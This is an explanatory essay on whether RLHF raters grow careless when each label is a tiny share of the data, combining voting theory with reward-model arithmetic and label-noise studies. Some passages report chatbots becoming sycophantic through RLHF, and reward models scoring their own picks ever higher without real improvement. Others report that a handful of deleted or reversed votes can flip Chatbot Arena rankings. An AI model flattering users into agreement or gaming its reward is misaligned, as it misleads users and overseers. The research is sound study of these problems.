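# Do human feedback raters take less care when each label is one among thousands?

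## What raters do and what careful rating means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of their output. These people are called raters, whether or not they are paid, and each judgement they record is a label, usually stating which of two responses is better. Developers gather labels from so many people that each rater supplies a tiny share of the data. Political scientists have long argued that a voter with almost no chance of changing a result has little reason to study the candidates, and the same seems to apply to raters. If so, developers may be training models on judgements that people made without much thought.

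### From one click to a trained model

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes how raters work at OpenAI, drawing on leaked instruction guides and the rating system itself. Hundreds of contractors do this work. Each picks a task from a dashboard and sees a prompt that a real ChatGPT user typed, sometimes with a summary of that user's earlier requests. The contractor writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several ChatGPT responses. One guide defines an excellent response partly by its style, which should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

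Strip this down to two responses, A and B, and a single click on A. The developer stores the prompt, both responses and the choice, along with everyone else's choices, and fits a reward model to the whole collection. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r, that predicts how well raters would like the response. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, and it turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

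P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that a rater chooses A over B is 50% when their scores are equal, about 73% when A's score is 1 higher and about 88% when it is 2 higher. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so a click on A raises r(A) slightly and lowers r(B) slightly. It also shifts the scores of similar responses.

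In the last stage, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The click on A affects the finished chatbot only through those scores, and it is one of a great many clicks that shape them, though a habit that many raters share can have a large effect. A click after four seconds counts as much as one after twenty minutes of checking, unless the developer does something to tell them apart.

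Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind the procedure: each person has a preference between the responses, the task captures it, and pooling the labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. They consider these assumptions reasonable where one response is clearly better, but much less so for questions about values, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

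### Who gives the feedback in 2026

AI companies buy much of this work through vendors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, hires workers through data work platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to make its models misbehave, according to one of its model reports, excerpted by ConductAtlas. Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 2,700 each, according to Anthropic's risk report as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Exchanges are not the same as labels, and most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of only rating fixed answers.

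Single projects are smaller. One that the vendor Mercor ran for Meta had about 5,000 labellers at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. *InterMT* (2025), a research dataset of preferences, relied on 30 full-time workers with eight-hour days. The average rater's share of the data therefore varies more than a thousandfold across operations, but the operations also differ in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of that share on care.

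Professionals do a growing share of the work, and many of them write scoring guides instead of choosing the response they prefer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge, explains that a computer can check whether code runs, but no automatic test shows whether a financial analysis is good. AI companies therefore pay people in the field to write the criteria for judging it. A worker writes a request, an ideal response and a detailed list of criteria, known as a rubric. Other workers grade the rubric or use it to judge a chatbot's responses. About 30,000 professionals a week work through Mercor alone. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says they include laid-off office workers, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs elsewhere. Anthropic's raters in 2022 were mostly US workers on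 Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that the company picked them partly for being prolific.

Chatbot companies also get free ratings from users who click a thumbs-up button. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that its training data may include user data from feedback or bug reports. These users have no supervisor and no wages to lose if they rate carelessly. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so a single click there may count for less than any other kind of label.

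Reports of pay vary widely. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and found a median wage of $15 an hour. The job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* showed a median advertised rate of $50 on 5 December 2026, and recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Part of the gap comes from who was counted. The survey reached people through union networks and social media, and it included search raters and content moderators as well as people who judge chatbots. Advertised rates also leave out unpaid time. Two thirds of the surveyed workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting. Some vendors, such as Claru in its *Conversational AI Rater*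 advertisement, offer a bonus for accuracy. None of these arrangements ties a rater's pay to how much the rater's labels change the model.

Raters often know little about where their labels go. The Mercor workers in 凤凰网's feature knew their projects by codename and the buyer only as "the client", and they had to guess how many others were on the same project. One team's name included the number 133, which might have meant hundreds of colleagues or thousands. AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote a worker who had labelled satellite images and still wondered what they were used for. Some raters get more information. In its *AI Rater Guidelines Writer* listing, Mercor promises that each project's posting "names the rate, the hours, and the client". Digital Today quotes a training guide for an OpenAI project that gives the purpose of the data and includes a request that freelancers not adjust their level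 of detail to what they assume "AI will need". But a rater who knows the client and the purpose may still not know how big the dataset is.

### Effort, consistency and honesty

A careful rater puts in effort, judges consistently and reports honestly. These can come apart, and each leaves a different trace.

Effort means reading both responses and checking what needs checking. Time spent relative to the length of the text is the obvious sign of effort, but a written critique that mentions details found only in that response is a better one. Time logs can overstate or understate effort. Chris, a television writer in 凤凰网's feature, logged less time than he worked because he read his instructions with the monitoring software off to look faster, and stopped the timer and continued unpaid when he ran over the limit.

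Consistency means applying the same standard each time. Its sign is repeat consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same answer when an item is shown again, preferably with the two responses in swapped positions. A rater who always clicks the left-hand response will fail this check when the positions are swapped, but one who always clicks the longer response will pass without reading either. Careful raters also change their minds on close calls, so a low score is stronger evidence of carelessness on easy items than on hard ones.

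Honesty means that the label is the rater's own work and matches what the rater concluded. Signs of dishonesty include an explanation that contradicts the choice and, where the rules forbid it, chatbot-written text. A retail expert in the same feature, whose job was to write requests that would defeat a chatbot, saw the time limit for each task fall from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and, against the rules, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write the requests. She also had another chatbot check whether the result looked machine-written. But a senior rater on Google projects, quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, described managers telling raters to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, instead of doing their own research.

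In an invented example, a user who is moving out after four years asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit to pay for repainting. Response A is long and indignant, and says that this is illegal everywhere and the user should refuse. Response B is shorter. It says that many places don't let landlords charge for ordinary wear, but that the answer depends on local law and the lease, and it asks where the user lives. A careful rater who has been asked to reward accuracy picks B.

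- In careless labelling, the rater puts in too little effort to judge the item. This rater notices that A is longer and clicks it after four seconds.
- In expressive labelling, the rater chooses for the satisfaction of giving the answer, whatever it does to the model. This rater reads both, sees that A overstates the law, and clicks A anyway because it feels good to side with a tenant.
- In dishonest labelling, the rater misreports a judgement. This rater concludes that B is better but clicks A, because reviewers on the project seem to like long answers and too many disagreements could cost the job.

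All three produce the same label. A perfectly careful rater might also produce it if the instructions say only "pick the more helpful response" and the rater takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, one of the readings Ghafouri and colleagues list. The careless rater would have picked B if B had been longer, and nobody would have noticed anything wrong.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that raters take less care when they believe their labels are a smaller share of the data, with pay, task and checking held fixed. Suppose a rater labels 500 items out of 10,000, a share of 5%. The developer then hires more raters, and the total grows to a million. The rater still labels the same items for the same wage under the same checks, but the share has fallen to 0.05%, a drop called dilution. If the hypothesis is right, a rater who learns of the dilution will read less, contradict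 earlier answers more often or misreport more. A rater who never learns of it should work as before, because the hypothesis is about what raters believe their share to be.

The dilution argument also assumes that the rater wanted to improve the model. Economists would call this an instrumental motive, a reason to act that comes from the act's effect on the outcome. If a rater never had that motive, dilution can't make them less careful by weakening it. Some raters clearly have it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found workers who took pride in shaping AI outputs and resented not being able to give feedback detailed enough to help. But 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. A rater who wants the model to fail has a reason to label badly, and dilution weakens that reason too.

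No published study seems to have tested this directly by telling preference raters different things about how much their labels count and measuring their care. There is plenty of evidence, though, that raters work under conditions that would produce poor labels whatever share of the total each label made up.

Pay is the most obvious reason for raters to take less care. Under a piece rate, or an hourly wage with a cap on paid minutes per task, careful reading costs the rater money. A rater at the vendor Telus told the union researchers that a task with a five-minute limit pays for five minutes even if it takes ten. Another Telus rater reported earning $14 an hour; at that wage, taking ten minutes on such a task cuts effective pay to $7 an hour. Most of the surveyed workers had target times to meet, and more than half of those thought the targets were often too short for accurate work. *The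 Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a rater on Google products who had to finish dozens of tasks a day within ten minutes each, and who suffered panic attacks.

Fatigue would harm ratings in a similar way, even if raters' motives stayed the same. Claru suggests sessions of four to five hours, but one Mercor worker remembered working several sixteen-hour days in a row.

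Vague instructions can lead even careful raters to produce bad labels. In the union survey, 86% found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear, and one fact-checker guessed that poor instructions cause three quarters of all unusable work. Sometimes the vagueness is deliberate. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts this with the approach of researchers at DeepMind, who asked raters whether a response broke specific rules. When two raters disagree under open-ended instructions like Anthropic's, both may have been careful.

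Some items are too hard for the rater. Several times a week or more, nearly half of the surveyed workers got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised material they weren't expert enough to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Other items give a rater no basis for a preference, so any answer is a non-attitude, meaning an answer from someone with no opinion on the question.

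A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so it can't also show why the rater made it. Comparing large projects with small ones doesn't solve this, because their raters, pay and quality of instructions also differ. Following one project over time doesn't solve it either. Almost every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands grew, the time limits shrank and the pay fell. The number of labels a rater has done grows over the same period, so if their work gets worse towards the end, any of these changes could be the cause.

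## How much one label counts and how much a shared habit counts

Suppose a developer shows the same two responses to an odd number of raters, n, and keeps whichever response most of them pick. One rater's label changes the result only if the other n − 1 raters split evenly. If each of them independently picks A with probability p, the chance of an even split is

C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((n − 1)/2)

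Here C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) is the number of ways the other raters can split evenly, and the rest of the formula is the probability of each split. With three raters and p = 0.5, the other two can disagree in two ways, each with probability 0.25, so the chance of an even split is 0.50.

| Raters on the item | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
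| 101 | 0.08 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

A rater on a panel of three or five has a lot of influence over the item unless the answer is obvious. *To vote or not to vote* (Owen and Grofman, 1984) calculates the chance that one vote decides the outcome in much larger groups, where p is the probability that a voter chooses a given one of two options. When p is exactly 0.5, the chance falls only with the square root of the number of voters, to about 0.0008 with a million voters and 0.00008 with a hundred million. It falls much faster when p is not 0.5, and with 1,000 voters and p = 0.6 it is around one in a hundred billion.

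That last figure applies only to someone who knows that p is 0.6. Fischer (1999), in *The Probability of Being Decisive*, objected that political scientists had been getting the probability wrong for more than twenty years by assuming that voters know in advance how the vote will divide. The remedy, which Good and Mayer published in 1975, is to average the chance of a tie over all the values of p that the voter thinks possible. If every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, the average is exactly 1/n, or about 1% for a panel of 101.

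Raters usually know a little more than that. The blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) discusses a proof by Toby Ord for elections where one vote share is the most likely and others become less likely on either side of it. In such elections, one vote has at least a 2u/n chance of deciding the result, where u is the probability that the underdog wins and n is the number of voters. On a panel of 101 raters where the less popular response has a 30% chance of winning, that is at least about 0.6%. But u can be tiny. The post gives the example of a presidential election in California, where 15 to 20 million people vote and the chance of a tie is far below one in 20 million because everyone knows which party will win. Similarly, one label is very unlikely to decide the result when one response is plainly better.

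Preference training doesn't work much like a majority vote, though. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a standard procedure in which each pair of responses gets a single label. No other rater can outvote that label, so it always decides the item. But the item is only one row in a dataset, and the label's importance depends on how much that row changes the reward model.

### One label in a reward model

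The textbook chapter in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that fitting a reward model to choices between pairs of responses is logistic regression on the differences between their scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds of choosing the first over the second, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the first.

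Take one kind of comparison, such as short against long answers to questions about tenancy. The dataset has N labels of this kind, and a share p of them favour the short answer. The best-fitting gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). If one rater switches from the long answer to the short one, p rises by 1/N. The slope of ln(p/(1 − p)) is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the gap grows by about

1 / (N p(1 − p))

With N = 10,000 and p = 0.7, this comes to 1/2,100, or about 0.0005, on a gap of 0.85. The predicted preference for the short answer rises from 70% to 70.01%. Chance variation in which raters saw these items gives the gap a standard error of about 0.022, some 46 times the effect of the switch.

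A label that disagrees with the majority changes the gap more than one that agrees. Deleting one of the 7,000 labels for the short answer lowers the gap by about 0.00014, while deleting one of the 3,000 for the long answer raises it by about 0.00033. The model already predicts that most people will choose the short answer, so another label for it has little effect.

A label almost always changes a reward model's scores by a tiny amount, unlike a vote, which almost always has no effect on the result but very occasionally decides it. Adding more labels of the same kind dilutes each one's effect proportionally, so ten times as many labels leave each with a tenth of the effect.

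Real reward models have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and retraining one without each label in turn would take far too much computation. Statisticians instead use influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point had slightly more weight. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The reward model was trained on 15,000 labels from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers switched 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, then looked for labels that made the model worse at predicting a separate set of choices in which the better response was short.

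Their method scored 0.8 at picking out the switched labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.71 in a similar test with labels that favoured flattery. They also ran it on the original labels and asked people to check the 100 it ranked as most harmful. The checkers judged 47 of these wrong, against 13 in a random 100. So influence functions can find labels that push a reward model the wrong way. The study did not measure how much any one of these labels changed a finished chatbot, but the arithmetic above suggests that for common kinds of comparison, one label hardly changes it.

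### What happens when many raters do the same thing

Now suppose that 20% of the labels are coin flips from raters who didn't read the responses, and that 70% of careful raters prefer the short answer. The recorded preference is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

The short answer still wins as long as some raters are careful, but by a smaller margin, because coin flips pull every preference towards 50% and never past it. To make up for 20% coin flips, a developer needs about 56% more labels to detect a slight preference with the same confidence.

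Suppose instead that those 20% always click the longer response, and that only 45% of careful raters prefer it. The recorded preference for the longer response is

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 100% = 56%

The habit has reversed the measured preference. A 20% habit of this kind produces a majority for the longer response whenever the true preference for it is between 37.5% and 50%. Collecting more labels from the same sort of people makes the wrong answer more certain. If a majority decides the item, the longer response wins about 89% of the time with 101 raters and nearly always with 1,001.

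No individual rater contributed much to this. Out of 10,000 labels, 2,000 come from people with the habit, and 900 of those would have favoured the longer response anyway. The habit changes the other 1,100. Each changed label moves the gap in scores by about 0.0004, and together they move it by 0.44, from −0.20 to +0.24. It would be almost true to tell any one of these raters that their label makes no difference, but it would be a bad thing to tell all of them.

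The next stage of training can make the error much larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to give the longer or the shorter response and β = 10, it ends up giving the longer one 12% of the time with careful labels and 92% of the time with the 20% habit. Switching a single label changes the gap between the two scores by 0.0005, which changes the odds by half a percent with the same β.

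Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. For a prompt containing a false belief, they average the log-odds that raters prefer a response that agrees with the belief to one that corrects it. If the average is above zero and the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model scores agreement higher on average, and mild optimisation makes the chatbot agree more. The average can favour agreement even when most comparisons favour correction, or the reverse, because a few very lopsided comparisons can outweigh many mild ones.

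They tested the prediction by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of responses to choose from, the winner agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average, and less often on the rest.

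This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies a bias in the scores, but weaker evidence about raters, because the experiment didn't observe any. People might favour agreement out of haste, out of kindness, or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. If so, users' thumbs-up clicks would be a riskier source of labels than hired raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the reasoning to changes in the raters' own state, which can shift many labels in the same direction at once.

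### Noisy labels in practice

Wu measured the damage from random error by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a share of the HH-RLHF labels before training. A coin flip is right half the time, so swapping 10% of the labels is like replacing 20% of them with coin flips. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between preferred and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters, and it took 33% to halve the gap for a model with 2 billion. By simple arithmetic, the gap should halve at 25% when preferences are slight.

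Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher, barely changed at first. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered it by less than one percentage point. This makes sense if random error shrinks the gaps between scores without reversing them, because accuracy depends only on which score is higher. A developer who watches only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of careless labelling.

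*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. A model trained on clean labels scored 0.843. The score fell to 0.804 with 25% random labels, to 0.757 with 50%, and to 0.532, close to guessing, when all the labels were random. Reward models seem to stay fairly accurate even when many labels are randomly careless.

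Noisy labels seem to let a reward model develop a bias that the raters never had. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped. Swapping half the labels removes all their information about quality, but the trained model still gives every response a score. Wu then generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. The model trained on half-swapped labels did no better than picking at random, as judged by the reward model trained on clean labels. Its own scores for its picks kept rising as it chose from more responses, so anyone relying on those scores would have thought the responses were getting better.

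Errors also don't fall evenly across items. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts two pairs. Nearly all raters will agree on the first, because one response plainly ignores the instructions, but the choice in the second depends on how much a rater values emotional support. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the widest gaps or those with the narrowest. Swapping the narrow ones reversed the smaller model's preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% for the wide ones. Raters who skim will also go wrong mostly on close calls, but a rater who guesses gets half of them right, whereas Wu swapped every one. Wu's test is therefore closer to a shared leaning on hard items than to ordinary carelessness.

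It is hard to say how much noise real datasets contain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the pairs in HH-RLHF are noisy. In the study by Min and colleagues, checkers reviewed 100 random labels from the helpfulness part of the dataset and judged only 13 wrong and another 18 ties. Wu's 50 online participants agreed with the dataset's labels 56% of the time. These figures measure different things, and none of them separates carelessness from honest disagreement or shows how much of the error points in one direction. Filtering out raters who contradict themselves won't answer that last question either, because it misses consistent habits.

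### When a single label or rater does matter

The N in the formula is the number of labels on similar comparisons, which can be tiny even in an enormous dataset. A project with a million labels might have ten on whether a landlord can charge for repainting. If seven of the ten favour the cautious answer, switching one label changes the count to six or eight, and the log-odds move by roughly 0.5 instead of 0.0005. The actual effect will usually be smaller, because a reward model also learns from labels on related questions. But where there are few related questions, the data constrain the score only weakly, and a handful of labels may determine it.

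*AnyRank* (2026) found the same weakness in a ranking of 15 robot control programs. The Bradley-Terry model put all 15 in order, though the data could not distinguish many of them, and some programs with few trials ranked near the top.

A rater who supplies hundreds of labels is another exception. Suppose again that one rater supplies 500 labels out of 10,000, and that this person always clicks the longer response while everyone else prefers it 45% of the time. If the 500 labels are spread evenly over the dataset, the recorded preference for longer responses rises to just under 48%. If they all fall in one specialised topic with 1,000 labels, the recorded preference in that topic rises to 72.5%. If the dataset grows to a million labels, the effect of an evenly spread habit becomes too small to notice, but the effect within the specialised topic stays the same unless some of the new labels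 are on that topic. A specialist who is one of two people rating tax questions therefore has a lot of influence, and might not know it.

Near-tied leaderboards are the best-studied exception. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. The votes feed a public ranking. The voters are unpaid, and each contributes a tiny share of the total, about as small as any rater's share gets.

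Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the top-ranked model. They estimated each vote's influence, deleted the most influential ones and refitted the ranking to check. Deleting two of the 57,477 votes was enough. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, then in second place, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The ranking model gave such upsets a low probability, so each one had a large effect on the scores, and the top two models were so close that removing both votes swapped their places.

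In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that deleting five of the same votes would be enough, and that reversing just three would have the same effect. We can learn little about the typical voter from these results, because the researchers searched all the votes for the few that mattered most, which no voter could do in advance. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random instead, the overall ranking barely moved.

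Other rankings are harder to change. Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 of 3,355 human votes to change the top model on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions. They suggest that expert raters and better questions explain this. But MT-bench also compared only six models, so the leader may have been further ahead. The study can't separate the two explanations.

In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) calculated how many false votes a claim that one model beats another can withstand. The number depends heavily on the size of the lead. If a model wins 55% of 10,000 comparisons with a rival, it is 1,000 votes ahead. Adding about 1,000 forged votes for the rival, or reversing about 500 real ones, would cancel that lead, and no statistical method can guarantee the result against many more than that. On 1.8 million real Arena votes, their method guaranteed the order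 of clearly separated models against about 2,000 forged votes. When they tested all pairs of models at once, it could not guarantee that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even if every vote was genuine.

Unlike forgers, bored voters presumably don't all push rankings in the same direction. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated uninterested voters by giving random labels to a share of about 55,000 Arena votes and tracking three models. With 1% random votes, one model fell two places and the others did not move. With 10%, or around 5,500 votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st. Luck would produce movement in both directions among closely ranked models with few votes each, and the three together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons. Zhao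 and colleagues could not estimate how many real Arena voters are uninterested, because a random vote looks the same as a sincere vote from someone with unusual taste.

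## What theories of voting predict for raters

Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1950s about why anyone puts effort into a vote that almost certainly changes nothing. Their theories give conflicting predictions about how a rater's work would change as the dataset grows, partly because some concern how much people learn before choosing and others what they choose.

### Why a voter might not study the candidates

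The standard calculation comes from Riker and Ordeshook, who built on the work of the economist Anthony Downs and published it in 1968. A person should vote if

p × B + D > C

Here p is pivotality, the chance that one vote changes the outcome. B is what the voter gains if the better side wins, D is any satisfaction from voting itself, such as the sense of having done a duty, and C is the time and trouble voting takes. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that p averaged 1 in 60 million in the 2008 US presidential election. For someone who stood to gain $10,000 if the better side won, the chance of deciding the election was therefore worth a sixtieth of a cent. On these numbers, people who vote must do so mostly for the satisfaction, D.

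Downs, in *Economic Theory of Political Action*, applied the same reasoning to learning about the parties. Information is worth getting only if the improvement in the decision is worth more than the time spent. But one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who picks the wrong party by mistake loses almost nothing. Economists call staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance. The OpenStax textbook page *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* quotes Downs's conclusion that for a great many citizens "rational behavior excludes any investment whatever in political information per se".

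Downs expected voters to choose with limited information rather than at random. They pick up some information without effort, from friends or the car radio, and they save effort by comparing the parties' general ideologies instead of their policies one by one. Raters learn little without effort, since what they need to know is mostly in the two responses, which they have to read. But they can take shortcuts too, such as judging by length, neat formatting or a confident tone. This makes rational ignorance more worrying for a developer, because shared shortcuts distort a reward model more than random guesses do.

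A group of poorly informed voters can still choose well. *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli, 2003) separates a weak version of rational ignorance, in which each voter learns very little, from a strong version, in which the election result is no better than a coin toss. In the model, a voter can acquire information that makes the vote right with probability 1/2 + x, and more accurate information takes more effort. As the electorate grows, each voter's x shrinks towards zero. Whether the majority still chooses well depends on how much effort it takes to learn a little.

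Suppose the right result is worth 1 to each voter, and becoming informed enough to be right with probability 1/2 + x costs x². Someone deciding alone would gather enough information to be certain. With about 10,000 voters, each is right only 50.3% of the time, but the majority is right about 74% of the time. As the electorate grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if the cost is x³, which makes small improvements in accuracy less costly, but falls toward 50% if the cost is x^1.5.

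Pooling is less protection against careless raters than against careless voters in Martinelli's model, who make their mistakes independently of one another. A label's influence also falls faster than a vote's as the numbers grow. Elections in his model stay close, so with a cost of x², multiplying the number of voters by a hundred makes a deciding vote only about ten times less likely, whereas multiplying the number of labels in a reward model by a hundred leaves each with a hundredth of the effect. If influence were a rater's only motive, and the benefit to users rose in proportion to the gap in scores, a cost of x² would no longer be low enough, and care would fall so fast that even the pooled labels would approach a coin toss. Real raters have wages and supervisors, so this is a worst case, but adding labels can't be relied on to make up for lost care.

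### Choosing for the satisfaction of it

Another group of theories starts from D, the satisfaction of voting. In 1984, Brennan and Buchanan compared voters to a crowd at a match, who cheer to show their loyalty, not because they expect the noise to win the game. Brennan and Lomasky's 1993 book *Democracy and Decision* described the expressive side of voting as action "undertaken for its own sake". A fan's pleasure doesn't halve when the crowd doubles, but it depends on which team the fan is cheering. The same kind of satisfaction gives a voter a reason to pick a particular side as well as to turn up.

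Tullock had shown in 1971 how this could lead people to vote for something they don't want. Someone might rather keep $100 than give it to charity, but belong to a group that is voting on whether to tax every member $100 for that charity. A yes vote costs this person $100 only if it decides the outcome. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is 10 cents. A voter who gets a dollar's worth of satisfaction from supporting the charity will vote yes whenever the chance of deciding the outcome is below 1%. If everyone feels the same way, the tax passes unanimously and they all lose $100 they wanted to keep.

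In the low-cost theory of expressive voting, people weigh the satisfaction of making a choice against its expected harm, and they choose for satisfaction once their vote is unlikely enough to decide the outcome. Tyran and Wagner suggest the 2016 Brexit referendum as an example. Many people expected Leave to lose, and some who had voted for it out of patriotism or protest said afterwards that they would have chosen Remain if they had known Leave could win.

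Critics object that anyone can explain any vote by adding a satisfaction term to fit it. The low-cost theory is less open to this charge, because it predicts that the same person will choose differently as their chance of deciding the outcome changes. Borah (2019), in *Voting Expressively*, derives expressive voting from a general attitude to risk. He starts from a game in which a player can't share $20 with a stranger but can give the stranger some chance of receiving all of it. Many players give away a small chance. They would never do this if they cared only about who ended up with the money and preferred to have it themselves. Borah proposes that people judge the choice as well as its result, and that they give themselves too much moral credit for a small chance of doing good. Voting for the noble option in a large election is similar, because one vote has only a small chance of changing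 the result.

In Borah's model, a choice earns no credit if it has no chance of affecting anything, whereas a sports fan can enjoy cheering at a television. Telling raters that a developer will discard certain labels, whatever the raters choose, would therefore remove the satisfaction of giving those labels under Borah's model, but not under the sports-crowd theory.

Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, argue that the satisfaction of voting often comes from doing what one believes is ethical. If so, an option that voters think morally better is more likely to win in a large election than in a small one, even if the mix of preferences is the same. One reason is that voters switch from self-interest to ethics as their votes become less likely to decide the result. The other is that people with weak ethical feelings stop voting, so the remaining voters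 have stronger ones.

Neither mechanism fully applies to paid raters. They have to answer every item, so those with weak feelings can't abstain, and they rarely stand to gain or lose money from the model's answers to tenants. Users who are shown a thumbs-up button are more like voters, since most can ignore it and those who click may feel strongly. Raters who think they are training their own replacement do have a self-interested reason to sabotage the labels. If they also take pride in honest work, dilution could improve their labels, because it weakens that reason without reducing their pride.

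More often, a rater who labels expressively would have to weigh satisfaction against concern for users. Suppose the rater would get 0.5 in satisfaction from siding with the indignant tenant and puts the harm to users at 2. The rater would then label accurately, but would side with the tenant if dilution by other labels cut the harm to 0.02. Because the rater has read both responses closely either way, a developer looking at time logs would see nothing wrong.

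### When sharing becomes an excuse

When one person's choice is unlikely to decide the outcome, doing the decent thing requires little sacrifice, but it can also seem pointless. Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2019), in *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Reasoning*, study the excuses that let people act selfishly and still think well of themselves, including "if I don't do it, someone else will". This excuse reflects what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for an outcome when others also bring it about.

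In a simplified form of their model, a person does the right thing if

v × e + m > c

where v is how much the person cares about others, e is how much good the act seems to do, m is the gain in reputation or self-respect, and c is the personal cost. An excuse works by lowering e. With v = 10, m = 2 and c = 6, the person acts only if e is above 0.4. A rater who puts the value of careful work at 0.5 will read both responses. If the thought of thousands of other raters lowers that to 0.3, the rater stops. The excuse doesn't have to be true. It could work on the only person who will ever label an item, if that person assumes that somebody else will catch the mistakes.

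Excuses can also spread. In Bénabou, Falk and Tirole's *Moral Narratives and Social Norms* (2026), people who cut corners share their excuses so that observers will think well of them, and the observers can then use those excuses themselves. People whose own conduct is not in question don't need excuses and tend not to pass them on. A remark such as "they have a million of these" might therefore spread faster in a group chat made up only of raters than in one where some members did other work.

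The moral-bias argument and the excuse argument seem to make opposite predictions from the same fact. *Narratives, Imperatives and Moral Reasoning* (Falk and Tirole, 2016), an early draft of the excuse theory, helps reconcile them with an analysis of when people make the sacrifices that behaving well requires.

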